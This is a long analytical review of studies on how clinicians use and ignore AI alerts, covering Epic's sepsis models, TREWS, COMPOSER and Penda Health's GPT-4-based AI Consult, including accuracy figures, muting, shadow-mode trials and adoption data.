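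This is partly because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Suppose a doctor worried about a patient ordered antibiotics. Her order would raise the score and could trigger an alert, which she would close because it contained nothing she didn't know. A study of accuracy would count the alert as correct, and a study of overrides would count her as having dismissed a correct alert. Both counts would be accurate, but combining them would wrongly suggest that she had ignored useful advice.

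In 85% of hospital stays involving sepsis, clinicians had ordered at least one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The study does not show how many alerts those orders set off.

Copying clinicians explains only part of the drop. Early predictions are also harder, because hospitals have less data on a patient who has just arrived. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from clinicians. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second test and the third, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Going by this comparison, more than half of the drop in Epic's model would have occurred even if it had not copied clinicians.

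The orders are also an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. She may order a lactate test as a precaution, and an alert an hour later could still persuade her to start treatment. The AUC was somewhat higher, at 0.55, when the researchers counted only antibiotics and fluids as signs of recognition. Even so, clinicians would have very little reason to keep reading alerts this weak.

### The second version

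Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. The researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

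| Health system | Share of patients with sepsis | AUC | PPV per patient | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new version performed better than the first in every health system. On the same patients, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. But most of the new version's alerts were still false, and a high AUC did not guarantee a high PPV. MetroHealth had the best AUC but only the third-best PPV, because so few of its patients had sepsis.

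The last two columns of the table measure the same alerts differently. The PPV per patient counts each patient once and treats the alert as correct if sepsis followed at any later point in the stay. The last column counts every score above the threshold, with a new score every 15 minutes, and treats a score as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours. The last column is closer to the experience of nurses who see every repeated alert, while the PPV per patient is closer for those who see one alert per patient. A hospital that quotes only the PPV per patient may not understand why the alerts annoy its staff.

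The new version also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, and at Michigan it was still 0.80. Dutta and colleagues found something similar at the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area, where the model ran in shadow mode, so alerts could not have influenced the doctors. Accuracy held up when they excluded scores recorded after blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after a lactate test, but precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed too.

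These results weaken one reason for ignoring the alert, but not the others. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alerts flagged 21% of all visits, close to the 18% of patients that the first version flagged at Michigan. It caught 82% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% at Michigan, although the populations and definitions differ. But the burden might feel much the same to staff, since only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

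That 11% is based on Sepsis-3, the definition that most researchers use. The PPV was 6.8% with the definition behind American hospital quality reports, and 5.9% with the one that public health agencies use. Whether a nurse was right to dismiss an alert can therefore depend on which official definition is used, which makes it harder to say how many overrides were appropriate.

These accuracy figures also exclude some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. In the four systems, 10% to 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score, so staff had to recognise those cases without it.

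### How muting can hide a true alert

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first to reduce the burden on clinicians. In a simulation using data from the four health systems, an eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV remained low. Muting can also block true alerts, because the first alert for a patient is often false and a true one may follow during the muted hours.

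In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where the second version was running in shadow mode without local retraining.

| Method | AUC | False alerts per true alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One result per patient | 0.86 | 6 |
| Hour by hour, looking eight hours ahead | 0.62 | 24 |
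| Hour by hour, with each alert muting the next eight hours | 0.53 | Not reported |

The first method overstates the model's accuracy. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alerts before that. For other patients, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alert. With muting, the model performed barely better than chance.

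A made-up case shows how a mute can hide a true alert:

1. A woman with a broken hip arrives in the emergency department at 10:00. Pain and dehydration have raised her heart rate, and her score crosses the threshold.
2. A nurse examines her, finds no infection and dismisses the alert. He is right, and the software mutes it until 18:00.
3. At 14:00 she has a fever and is breathing fast. Her score is now far above the threshold, but no alert appears.
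4. At 16:00 she meets the criteria for sepsis, two hours before the mute ends.

The hospital's alert log would contain one false alert and one correct dismissal. Nobody ignored a valid warning, but the system never issued the one that was needed. If the nurses had been told to rely on the alert, they might even have taken its absence as reassurance, as clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did when an AI withheld its predictions.

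The timing of high scores and sepsis onset at the Boston hospitals makes such cases likely. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of scores reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Nearly three-quarters of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours. An eight-hour mute that starts soon after arrival therefore covers much of the period when sepsis is most likely to begin.

The AUC of 0.53 probably overstates the harm from muting, though. In the simulation, every alert started a mute, including the correct ones. If an alert warned of sepsis six hours ahead, the muted hours that followed presumably lowered the AUC, even though staff had already been warned. The AUC also doesn't show how many patients lost their only timely alert, which a hospital would want to know. The hospitals had also not retrained the model. At Mass General Brigham, which had retrained it, the AUC for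 sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.84 without muting.

Some muting rules in use silence alerts for much longer than eight hours. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes alerts based on Epic's model at 14 hospitals run by Ochsner Health, mostly in Louisiana. If a doctor answered that the patient did not have sepsis, or was already getting adequate treatment, the software muted the doctors' alert for 24 hours. The nurses' version asked three questions, about signs of infection, other symptoms and failing organs, and a single "no" also muted it for 24 hours. A correct "no" in the morning could leave a patient without an alert until the next day.

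The Ochsner data also show that a low rate of action can be misleading. Nurses answered "yes" to all three questions for 237 patients but started the sepsis treatment protocol for only 39 of them, or 16%. For 182 of the others, they recorded that the patient was already receiving appropriate care. If those entries are accurate, the alert was right about most of these patients, but their care did not need to change.

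The 16% covers only patients whom a nurse had already judged likely to have sepsis, so Fixler and colleagues are too generous when they present it as an improvement on the 8% to 12% of all Ochsner's alerts that led to any action. The 39 patients account for 2% of the 1,959 screenings that nurses began.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins developed its own model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and introduced it at five hospitals from April 2018. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) tracked how doctors and other prescribers responded to its alerts until March 2020. The alert was an icon in the list of patients and did not block the screen. A clinician who clicked on it saw the reasons for the alert and could record whether the patient had sepsis, but was not required to.

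| | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient visits screened | 469,419 | |
| Visits with an alert | 31,591 | 6.7% of visits |
| Alerts that a clinician evaluated | 28,243 | 89% of alerts |
| Evaluated within three hours | 22,982 | 73% of alerts |
| Alerts that a clinician confirmed as sepsis | 10,644 | 38% of evaluated alerts |

The 89% response rate is far above the 6% to 45% that Henry and colleagues cite for earlier systems. The model flagged 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases, and about a quarter of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis by the researchers' definition.

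Clinicians opened alerts at similar rates whether or not the patient had sepsis, but they were selective about which ones they confirmed. They confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients with sepsis, and the published totals imply that they confirmed about 25% of the evaluated alerts for other patients. So they were not just clicking "yes" or "no" out of habit, a possibility that a high response rate alone could not have ruled out.

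By the same arithmetic, about half of the confirmed alerts were for patients who did not have sepsis by the researchers' definition. Some of these patients may have had infections that clinicians were right to treat, but others may have received antibiotics because clinicians trusted the alert too much. Henry and colleagues did not measure over-prescription and left that question to later work.

Patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner when clinicians used the tool. After adjustment for differences between patients, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.12 hours shorter when a clinician evaluated the alert within three hours. When a clinician confirmed the alert within that time, the median was 1.85 hours shorter than when clinicians dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it in time.

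This doesn't prove that the alert sped up treatment, because nobody randomly assigned patients to have their alerts confirmed. A doctor who records that a patient has sepsis will order antibiotics sooner than one who records that the patient doesn't, and might have done so without the alert. The 1.12-hour figure is more informative because dismissals count as use of the tool, but clinicians who answer alerts promptly may also order antibiotics promptly.

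A separate study of patient outcomes found lower mortality from sepsis and shorter organ failure, according to Mirugwe (2026) in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The essay calls the study a trial, but it was also observational, so the same doubts apply. Financial interests are another reason for caution. Johns Hopkins has licensed the technology to Bayesian Health, a company founded by Suchi Saria, one of the study's senior authors. Saria and the university own shares in the company, and she and Henry are entitled to a share of the revenue.

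Data on who failed to respond help in judging rival explanations of disuse. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the past day. They were 22% more likely to do so if they worked in the emergency department, and 22% more likely if they had recently used the tool. Wrong dismissals were more common in the evening and at night, and for patients who lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. Henry and colleagues suggest that a heavier workload could have contributed to the evening and night dismissals.

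Clinicians also wrongly dismissed 712 of the 2,463 alerts (29%) that they evaluated in time for sepsis patients who went on to need a substantial course of antibiotics. A prediction should help most with patients who have no obvious symptoms, but alerts about these patients are also the hardest to believe.

### COMPOSER and a redesigned emergency alert

COMPOSER, an emergency department system from the University of California San Diego, addresses false alerts by declining to make some predictions. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it labels a patient "indeterminate" when the data are faulty or unlike its training data, instead of producing a score that is probably unreliable.

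Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 sepsis patients, comparing those treated before and after two emergency departments began sending COMPOSER's alerts to nurses. Physician's Weekly reports that the in-hospital death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms, which implies a change from about 11% to 9%. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments rose by five percentage points.

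This is stronger evidence of benefit than any accuracy figure, but the study had no randomised control group. It ran from January 2021 to April 2023, when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital and how staff worked. Staff who know their hospital has begun a sepsis project may also diagnose milder cases, as Dutta and colleagues warned about Epic's model.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) evaluates the other system, which replaced failed alerts at Intermountain Medical Center in Utah. An earlier rule-based alert had performed worse than expected, and a screening process for triage nurses generated so many false alerts when it was first introduced that clinicians disengaged.

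For the next attempt, the developers asked clinicians what they would tolerate. Clinicians said the tool should find 80% of sepsis patients and give fewer than 15 false alerts a day. They also reviewed individual cases before agreeing on a threshold. The new model paged the charge nurse, who coordinates the department, instead of interrupting everyone. Over 15 months and 93,773 visits, it found 76% of the sepsis patients and gave about ten false alerts a day.

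Clinicians tended to reject alerts that relied only on vital signs, and wanted to see a raised white blood cell count as well. The developers therefore moved the alert from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival, when more blood results were available. Accuracy barely improved, but Brown and colleagues report that clinicians' trust in the alert "improved substantially". The paper gives no response rate, so this rests on the researchers' impression.

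The alert's PPV was 5.8%, half that of Epic's first model at Michigan. The PPV clinicians experienced was probably higher, because Brown and colleagues counted only severe cases that went to intensive care and treated alerts for milder cases as false. Still, clinicians kept using the alert despite receiving about 17 alerts for each severe case. Of 352 patients, the model also identified 100 whom the triage nurses' screening had missed, so its alerts often gave the department new information.

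### What might keep clinicians responding

It is tempting to conclude that clinicians use accurate models and ignore inaccurate ones. The table shows why the evidence is less tidy.

| | Epic version 1, Michigan | Intermountain redesign | TREWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients flagged | 18% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 33% | 76% | 82% |
| PPV | 12% | 6% | About 25% |
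| Who received the alert | Not shown in the validation | Charge nurse, by page and email | Any treating clinician, as an icon |
| Evidence of response | None from the validation | Developers' impression of greater trust | 89% evaluated, 38% of those confirmed |

The two systems that clinicians accepted flagged about one patient in 15 or 20, while the one that prompted complaints, at Michigan, flagged nearly one in five. Their PPVs don't show the same split. Three hospital systems are far too few to settle the matter, particularly since they defined sepsis differently. But the pattern fits the TREWS finding that clinicians responded more slowly after a day with many alerts, as well as the nurses' complaint in 2020 about the number of alerts.

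Another plausible difference is that TREWS alerts give clinicians more new information. TREWS leaves antibiotics out of its inputs, so a doctor's prescription can't trigger an alert about her own patient, as it could with Epic's first model. If more alerts therefore arrive before clinicians suspect sepsis, checking each one is more useful to them.

Clinicians' response to TREWS is harder to attribute to the form of its alerts, which did not interrupt anyone. Passive displays usually get less response than pop-ups, as they did in the study of tobacco alerts. Clinicians may have found the TREWS icon worth opening because it led to an explanation and the patient's treatment status. Nurses could also screen an alert first and pass it on if they saw signs of a new infection.

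Organisational effort may matter as much as any of this. Before TREWS went live at a hospital, educators met the clinicians, recruited supporters among them and adapted the process to their work. Weekly emails then summarised how often each unit used the tool. Mirugwe thinks that designing TREWS with clinicians was a major reason for its success, but acknowledges that the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Clinicians may also have responded to alerts partly because their use was being monitored. That is unlikely to be the only reason, since they confirmed alerts selectively, but a hospital that adopted the model without the monitoring might see a much lower response rate.

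The response to TREWS may not have lasted. The 89% is an average that covers two years at the first hospital but 11 months at the last. Because the hospitals started at different times, enthusiastic new users at the later ones could have hidden a decline among clinicians at the first.

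## Language-model tools in clinics: usage logs from live deployments

A sepsis model covers one condition, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can generate advice about almost any patient from a clinician's typed notes. Physicians who reviewed such advice in working clinics have mostly rated it highly, but clinicians still left much of it unopened or changed nothing after opening it.

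### Accurate advice and falling use

Researchers tested SHAKED, a decision aid built on several language models, for four weeks in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. They compared a unit that had the tool with a parallel unit that did not. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The two units treated 1,138 patients. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Yet doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

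Each further hour on shift cut the odds of a doctor opening the tool by 28%. Odds are the probability of use divided by the probability of non-use. If a doctor opened the tool half the time at the start of a shift, at this rate she would open it about 21% of the time after four hours and 7% after eight.

The tool presumably gave equally good advice at both ends of a shift, so its accuracy can't explain this decline. More likely, the cost of checking (C) in the response rule rose during the shift. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but hours on shift are only a rough measure of tiredness. Doctors near the end of a shift may also be handing over patients instead of assessing new ones.

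Tiredness within a shift doesn't explain the fall over four weeks either. Doctors start each shift afresh, so unless shifts became longer, tiredness should have lowered use about as much in the first week as in the last. Something else probably changed. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which of the tool's answers they could predict.

Doctors had not given up on the tool, since the odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. An appropriate output can also just repeat what the doctor has already decided, so the 99% appropriateness figure doesn't show how often the tool was worth opening. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units, which could mean that the tool doesn't speed up care, or that doctors used it too little to have a visible effect. The fall in use is therefore weak evidence that SHAKED was inaccurate, and better evidence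 that doctors didn't think it was worth the time for most tasks late in a shift.

### Ratings from the people who use a tool

Usage moved in the opposite direction at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship, and works without a doctor in the room. In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic medical record system. Pressing it sent the notes from the visit, without the patient's name, to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which returned advice on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

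*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 258,106 visits. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians gave 31% of the responses a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 99.5% of these ratings were positive.

The ratings, which look almost unanimously positive, come from at most about 9% of visits, and clinicians used the tool in only 21.7% of visits over the whole period. People who find a tool useless tend to stop opening it, and they can't rate advice they didn't request, so their opinions drop out of the average.

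Average ratings can rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 clinicians use a tool equally often. Half rate 95% of its responses positively and the other half rate 60% positively, so the average is 77.5%. If the second half stops using it, the average rises to 95% while use falls by half. A manager who looked only at the ratings would think the tool was getting better.

In interviews, some of Penda's clinicians said they opened AI Consult only for complex or unclear cases. One compared using it for simple cases to typing one plus one into a calculator. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfidence will limit the benefit of a tool that clinicians must choose to open. That is plausible, but they did not review the visits in which clinicians didn't open the tool, so they couldn't tell how many of those patients would have benefited.

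Their logs also recorded visits rather than individual clinicians, so a rising total could have hidden people who tried the tool and gave up. Duke University's hospitals tracked individual users of Scout, which searches and summarises patients' records but doesn't recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users rose from 317 to 1,299 within two weeks when the hospitals opened Scout to all eligible clinicians. Among earlier users, only 59.8% used it in the month after their first, and 45.9% did so in the sixth month. The launch brought in newcomers far faster than earlier users were dropping out.

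Retention figures depend on which clinicians they include. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, about 91% of emergency clinicians who had ever used an AI note-writing tool were still using it about a year after it was introduced. But these continuing users made up only 49% of the 414 clinicians in the follow-up, because nearly half had apparently never started. Retention may also differ for decision aids, which give clinicians more to read instead of taking over work they have to do for every patient, as note-writing tools do.

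Surveys miss non-users as well. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of Mayo Clinic staff at the start and end of a two-month trial of ChatGPT. Reported use barely changed, from 90% of respondents to 88%. But 20 of 28 clinicians answered the first survey and only 17 of 35 answered the second. If none of the non-respondents used the tool, actual use fell from 64% to 43%.

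The respondents also changed what they used it for. The share who mentioned clinical reasoning fell from 55% to 29%, and documentation and summarising became the most common use. The surveys were small and anonymous, so some of the change may be due to different people answering. Still, a clinician can stop using a language model as a decision aid but keep using it regularly for other tasks, and a count of active users would not detect this.

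### Opening the tool without following it

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines what Penda's clinicians did with the advice. In September 2024, clinicians opened AI Consult in 81% of consultations at one clinic and 41% at another. Both clinics had the same tool, so differences in staff, patients or local management probably explain the gap.

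A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed type of advice. The panel found that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines and 86% were helpful. In 62% of visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. Many of these visits needed no change, since the reviewers had no safety concern about the original notes in 63% of all visits. But in 362 visits, a quarter of the total, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the tool.

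The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 58% of them. They adopted only 22% of the beneficial advice. This looks like the reverse of selective response, as if clinicians preferred the potentially harmful advice.

A less alarming explanation is that clinicians are generally reluctant to edit a finished plan, which could account for much of the gap. In most of the cases that reviewers rated as major safety concerns, the tool had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who leaves her notes unchanged therefore appears to have followed the harmful advice in these cases, but to have rejected the advice when it was good.

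### The "left in red" rate and shadow mode

Penda redesigned AI Consult in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the new version works:

1. The clinician fills in part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on. The software sends everything entered so far to the model.
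2. The model returns a colour. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or leave. Red opens a window that she has to acknowledge before continuing.
3. She can then change her decision or keep it. If she changes it, the software runs the model again and displays a new colour.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Early versions also displayed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick so that they would not keep waiting.

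To monitor how clinicians responded to alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last output was red for at least one part of the record. For example, if a clinician gets a red alert for prescribing an antibiotic for a viral cold and removes the drug, the next output will probably be green or yellow. If she acknowledges the alert but keeps the prescription, the visit counts as left in red. The rate therefore reflects what clinicians do after acknowledging an alert, which the acknowledgement alone does not.

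Red outputs can also clear for reasons unrelated to the alert. For example, a clinician might add a missing blood pressure reading that she was going to record anyway. To allow for this, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool and ran it in shadow mode for the others, which meant the model read their notes and logged a colour without showing it to them. The final analysis covered nearly 40,000 visits, with 57 clinicians who had the tool and 49 who didn't.

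At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red output, and over the first month the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who were supposed to see the alerts. This comparison with the shadow-mode group showed that the alerts were changing very little. Without it, Penda could have credited the tool with every red output that cleared. Penda would not have learned this from the clinicians' ratings, since about 87% were positive in the first two weeks, the lowest share in the study.

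The weak response would matter less if the red alerts had been wrong. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed a sample of visits for clinically meaningful errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Part of the visit | Errors when left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
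| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Red was a useful warning of errors in history, diagnosis and treatment, but not in tests, where the error rate was similar for every colour. Even for diagnosis, the panel found no meaningful error in more than half of the visits left in red, so a hospital shouldn't aim for a left-in-red rate of zero. The panel is also an imperfect standard, because two physicians reviewing the same visit had low agreement on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

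### Why the alerts changed so little at first

The "left in red" rate can't show whether a clinician rejected an alert or never saw it, so Penda's staff watched clinicians at every clinic and collected their feedback. They found several problems.

| Problem | Penda's response |
| --- | --- |
| The model answered slowly when many clinicians used it at once | Rewrote the software, which cut the average wait to under three seconds |
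| Clinicians wrote their notes late, sometimes after the patient had collected the medicine | Coached them to write notes during the visit |
| The model asked for tests or details that the clinics didn't use | Changed its instructions |
| Clinicians left sound advice unheeded | Coaching, recognition and peer ranking |

Early on, red alerts also did not always appear. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements. An auditor who saw only the model's outputs might have concluded that the clinician ignored repeated warnings.

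From March 2025, Penda tried to improve how clinicians responded to the tool's alerts. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others every week, and training sessions used real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Penda also sent each clinician their own left in red rate and their decile among their peers. Many were surprised by their ranking, which suggests that they had not consciously decided to ignore the tool.

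The "left in red" rate fell to 20% among clinicians who had the tool, while it stayed at 40% in the shadow-mode group. The difference in errors between the two groups also grew.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction from March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

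These are relative reductions compared with the shadow-mode group. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, so the improvement between them is likely but not certain. The physicians judged only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Better note-taking may explain part of the gain, especially for history, where the reduction was largest.

Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, or very roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time per treatment error prevented, although it also prevented other kinds of errors in that time. Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

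OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians on the panel. Several authors work for OpenAI, and most of the others work for Penda. These conflicts of interest are a reason to want independent confirmation, although random assignment and blinded review limit how much they could have affected the error rates.

### Did coaching fix the users or the tool?

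The study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of changes to the tool, because every clinician with the tool got both. Penda sped up the software and changed the model's instructions during the first month, then began coaching in March. Coaching only half of these clinicians would have shown how much it added.

Penda probably needed both the software changes and the coaching. Clinicians can't act on an alert that arrives after the patient has left, however well they are coached, and faster software doesn't help if they close every alert unread. Late note-taking is harder to classify as a software problem or a clinician problem. The tool depended on clinicians writing notes during the visit, and some didn't, which is misalignment as defined earlier. Penda solved this by changing the clinicians' habits to suit the tool.

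Coaching also helped some clinicians more than others. Among the most responsive tenth, the "left in red" rate fell from 20% or less to zero. Among the least responsive tenth, it rose again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were generally disengaged. The group average alone wouldn't have revealed them, because it fell by about half. A rate of zero isn't necessarily ideal, since a clinician who changes every plan until the red disappears will sometimes change a good one.

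A later trial tested the redesigned tool without added incentives to use it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without it from April to July 2025. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The physicians also judged whether clinicians had been right to follow or ignore the advice.

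| What the clinician did | Alerts | Decision judged justified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Clinicians at least partly followed 77% of the alerts, so they seem to respond somewhat to the repaired tool even without peer ranking. But some of them had probably received the earlier coaching. The trial also switched the tool off for its control group instead of running it in shadow mode, so nobody knows how many of the changes clinicians would have made anyway.

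The panel considered only 8% of outright refusals of the advice appropriate, lower than the 12% that Nanji and colleagues' reviewers found for kidney and interaction alerts. But the panel's physicians had also rated the advice itself, which may have made them less sympathetic to anyone who departed from it.

Following the advice more often might not have measurably helped patients, either. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the design or analysis.

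Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that even the unhelpful ones are seldom wrong. Half is a high rate compared with sepsis alerts. One yellow alert prompted her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold, and she heard signs of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed. She could have ignored that alert without changing the "left in red" rate.

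### Fewer first alerts as a sign of learning

In the 2025 rollout, the share of visits where the model's first output was red for at least one part of the record fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the shadow-mode group. Changes to the model's instructions can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same model. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

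They found that initial alerts about both history and treatment became less common. No earlier alert about the diagnosis or treatment could have caused the drop in history alerts, but clinicians might just have worked out what to write to avoid them. The drop in treatment alerts is harder to achieve through note-taking alone, but an earlier alert about the history or diagnosis could have led to a better prescription. Learning is the simplest explanation for both drops, though neither proves it.

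The "left in red" rate fell partly because there were fewer first alerts. By the end, the tool group had about 57 visits left in red for every 100 that started red, compared with 80 to 90 in the shadow-mode group. Some visits turn red only later, so these figures don't give the share of red alerts that clinicians corrected. But the gap suggests that clinicians with the tool were correcting more alerts as well as setting off fewer.

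If clinicians keep learning, they will eventually have good reason to pay the tool less attention. Something like this happened with a simpler program that helped family doctors take patients off unnecessary stomach-acid drugs. *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing* reports that most doctors stopped using the program after the study. Several said they had learned its main message and no longer needed the program. Others had no time or no suitable patients, or had lost the program when they renewed a software licence.

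Penda could test whether its clinicians have learned something lasting by moving the tool group into shadow mode for a few weeks. If the rate of first red outputs stayed near 35%, the clinicians would have kept what they learned. If it climbed back towards 45%, they would still depend on the alerts.

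## What clinicians say and do: interviews, observation and workarounds

Penda's staff could see from the logs which visits ended with a red alert still in place, but they had to watch clinicians to learn that some wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine. Researchers who study sepsis alerts have mostly asked clinicians about them instead of watching them being used. Clinicians complain about false alerts, and almost as often about correct alerts for patients they are already treating. Observers of another hospital system found nurses skipping a safety check in ways the log recorded as correct use.

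### Why clinicians dismiss sepsis alerts

The main evidence comes from four American hospitals and three English trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed users of Epic's first model in Chicago, and Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed trainees about Penn State's alert. Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (*Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, 2019) surveyed staff at a University of Pennsylvania hospital in Philadelphia within six hours of each alert, so they had little time to forget their reactions. Khan and Schnipper (*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, 2026) asked clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston about pop-ups of all kinds, and the clinicians often mentioned sepsis pop-ups as an example of unhelpful ones. Lazzarino, Borek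 and colleagues (*Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*) interviewed and observed staff at the three trusts.

| Place | Type of alert | Who took part | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago | Epic's first model | 5 resident doctors, 5 nurses | Interviews, 2023 |
| Philadelphia | Machine-learning model | 180 nurses' and 107 prescribers' responses to 362 alerts | Survey after each alert, 2016 |
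| Penn State | Fixed rules | 92 of 673 trainees | Survey, 2022 |
| Boston | Pop-ups in general | 15 clinicians, 7 people who manage alerts | Interviews, 2023–24 |
| England | Fixed rules | 13 nurses, 9 senior doctors | Interviews and 12 observation sessions, 2022–23 |

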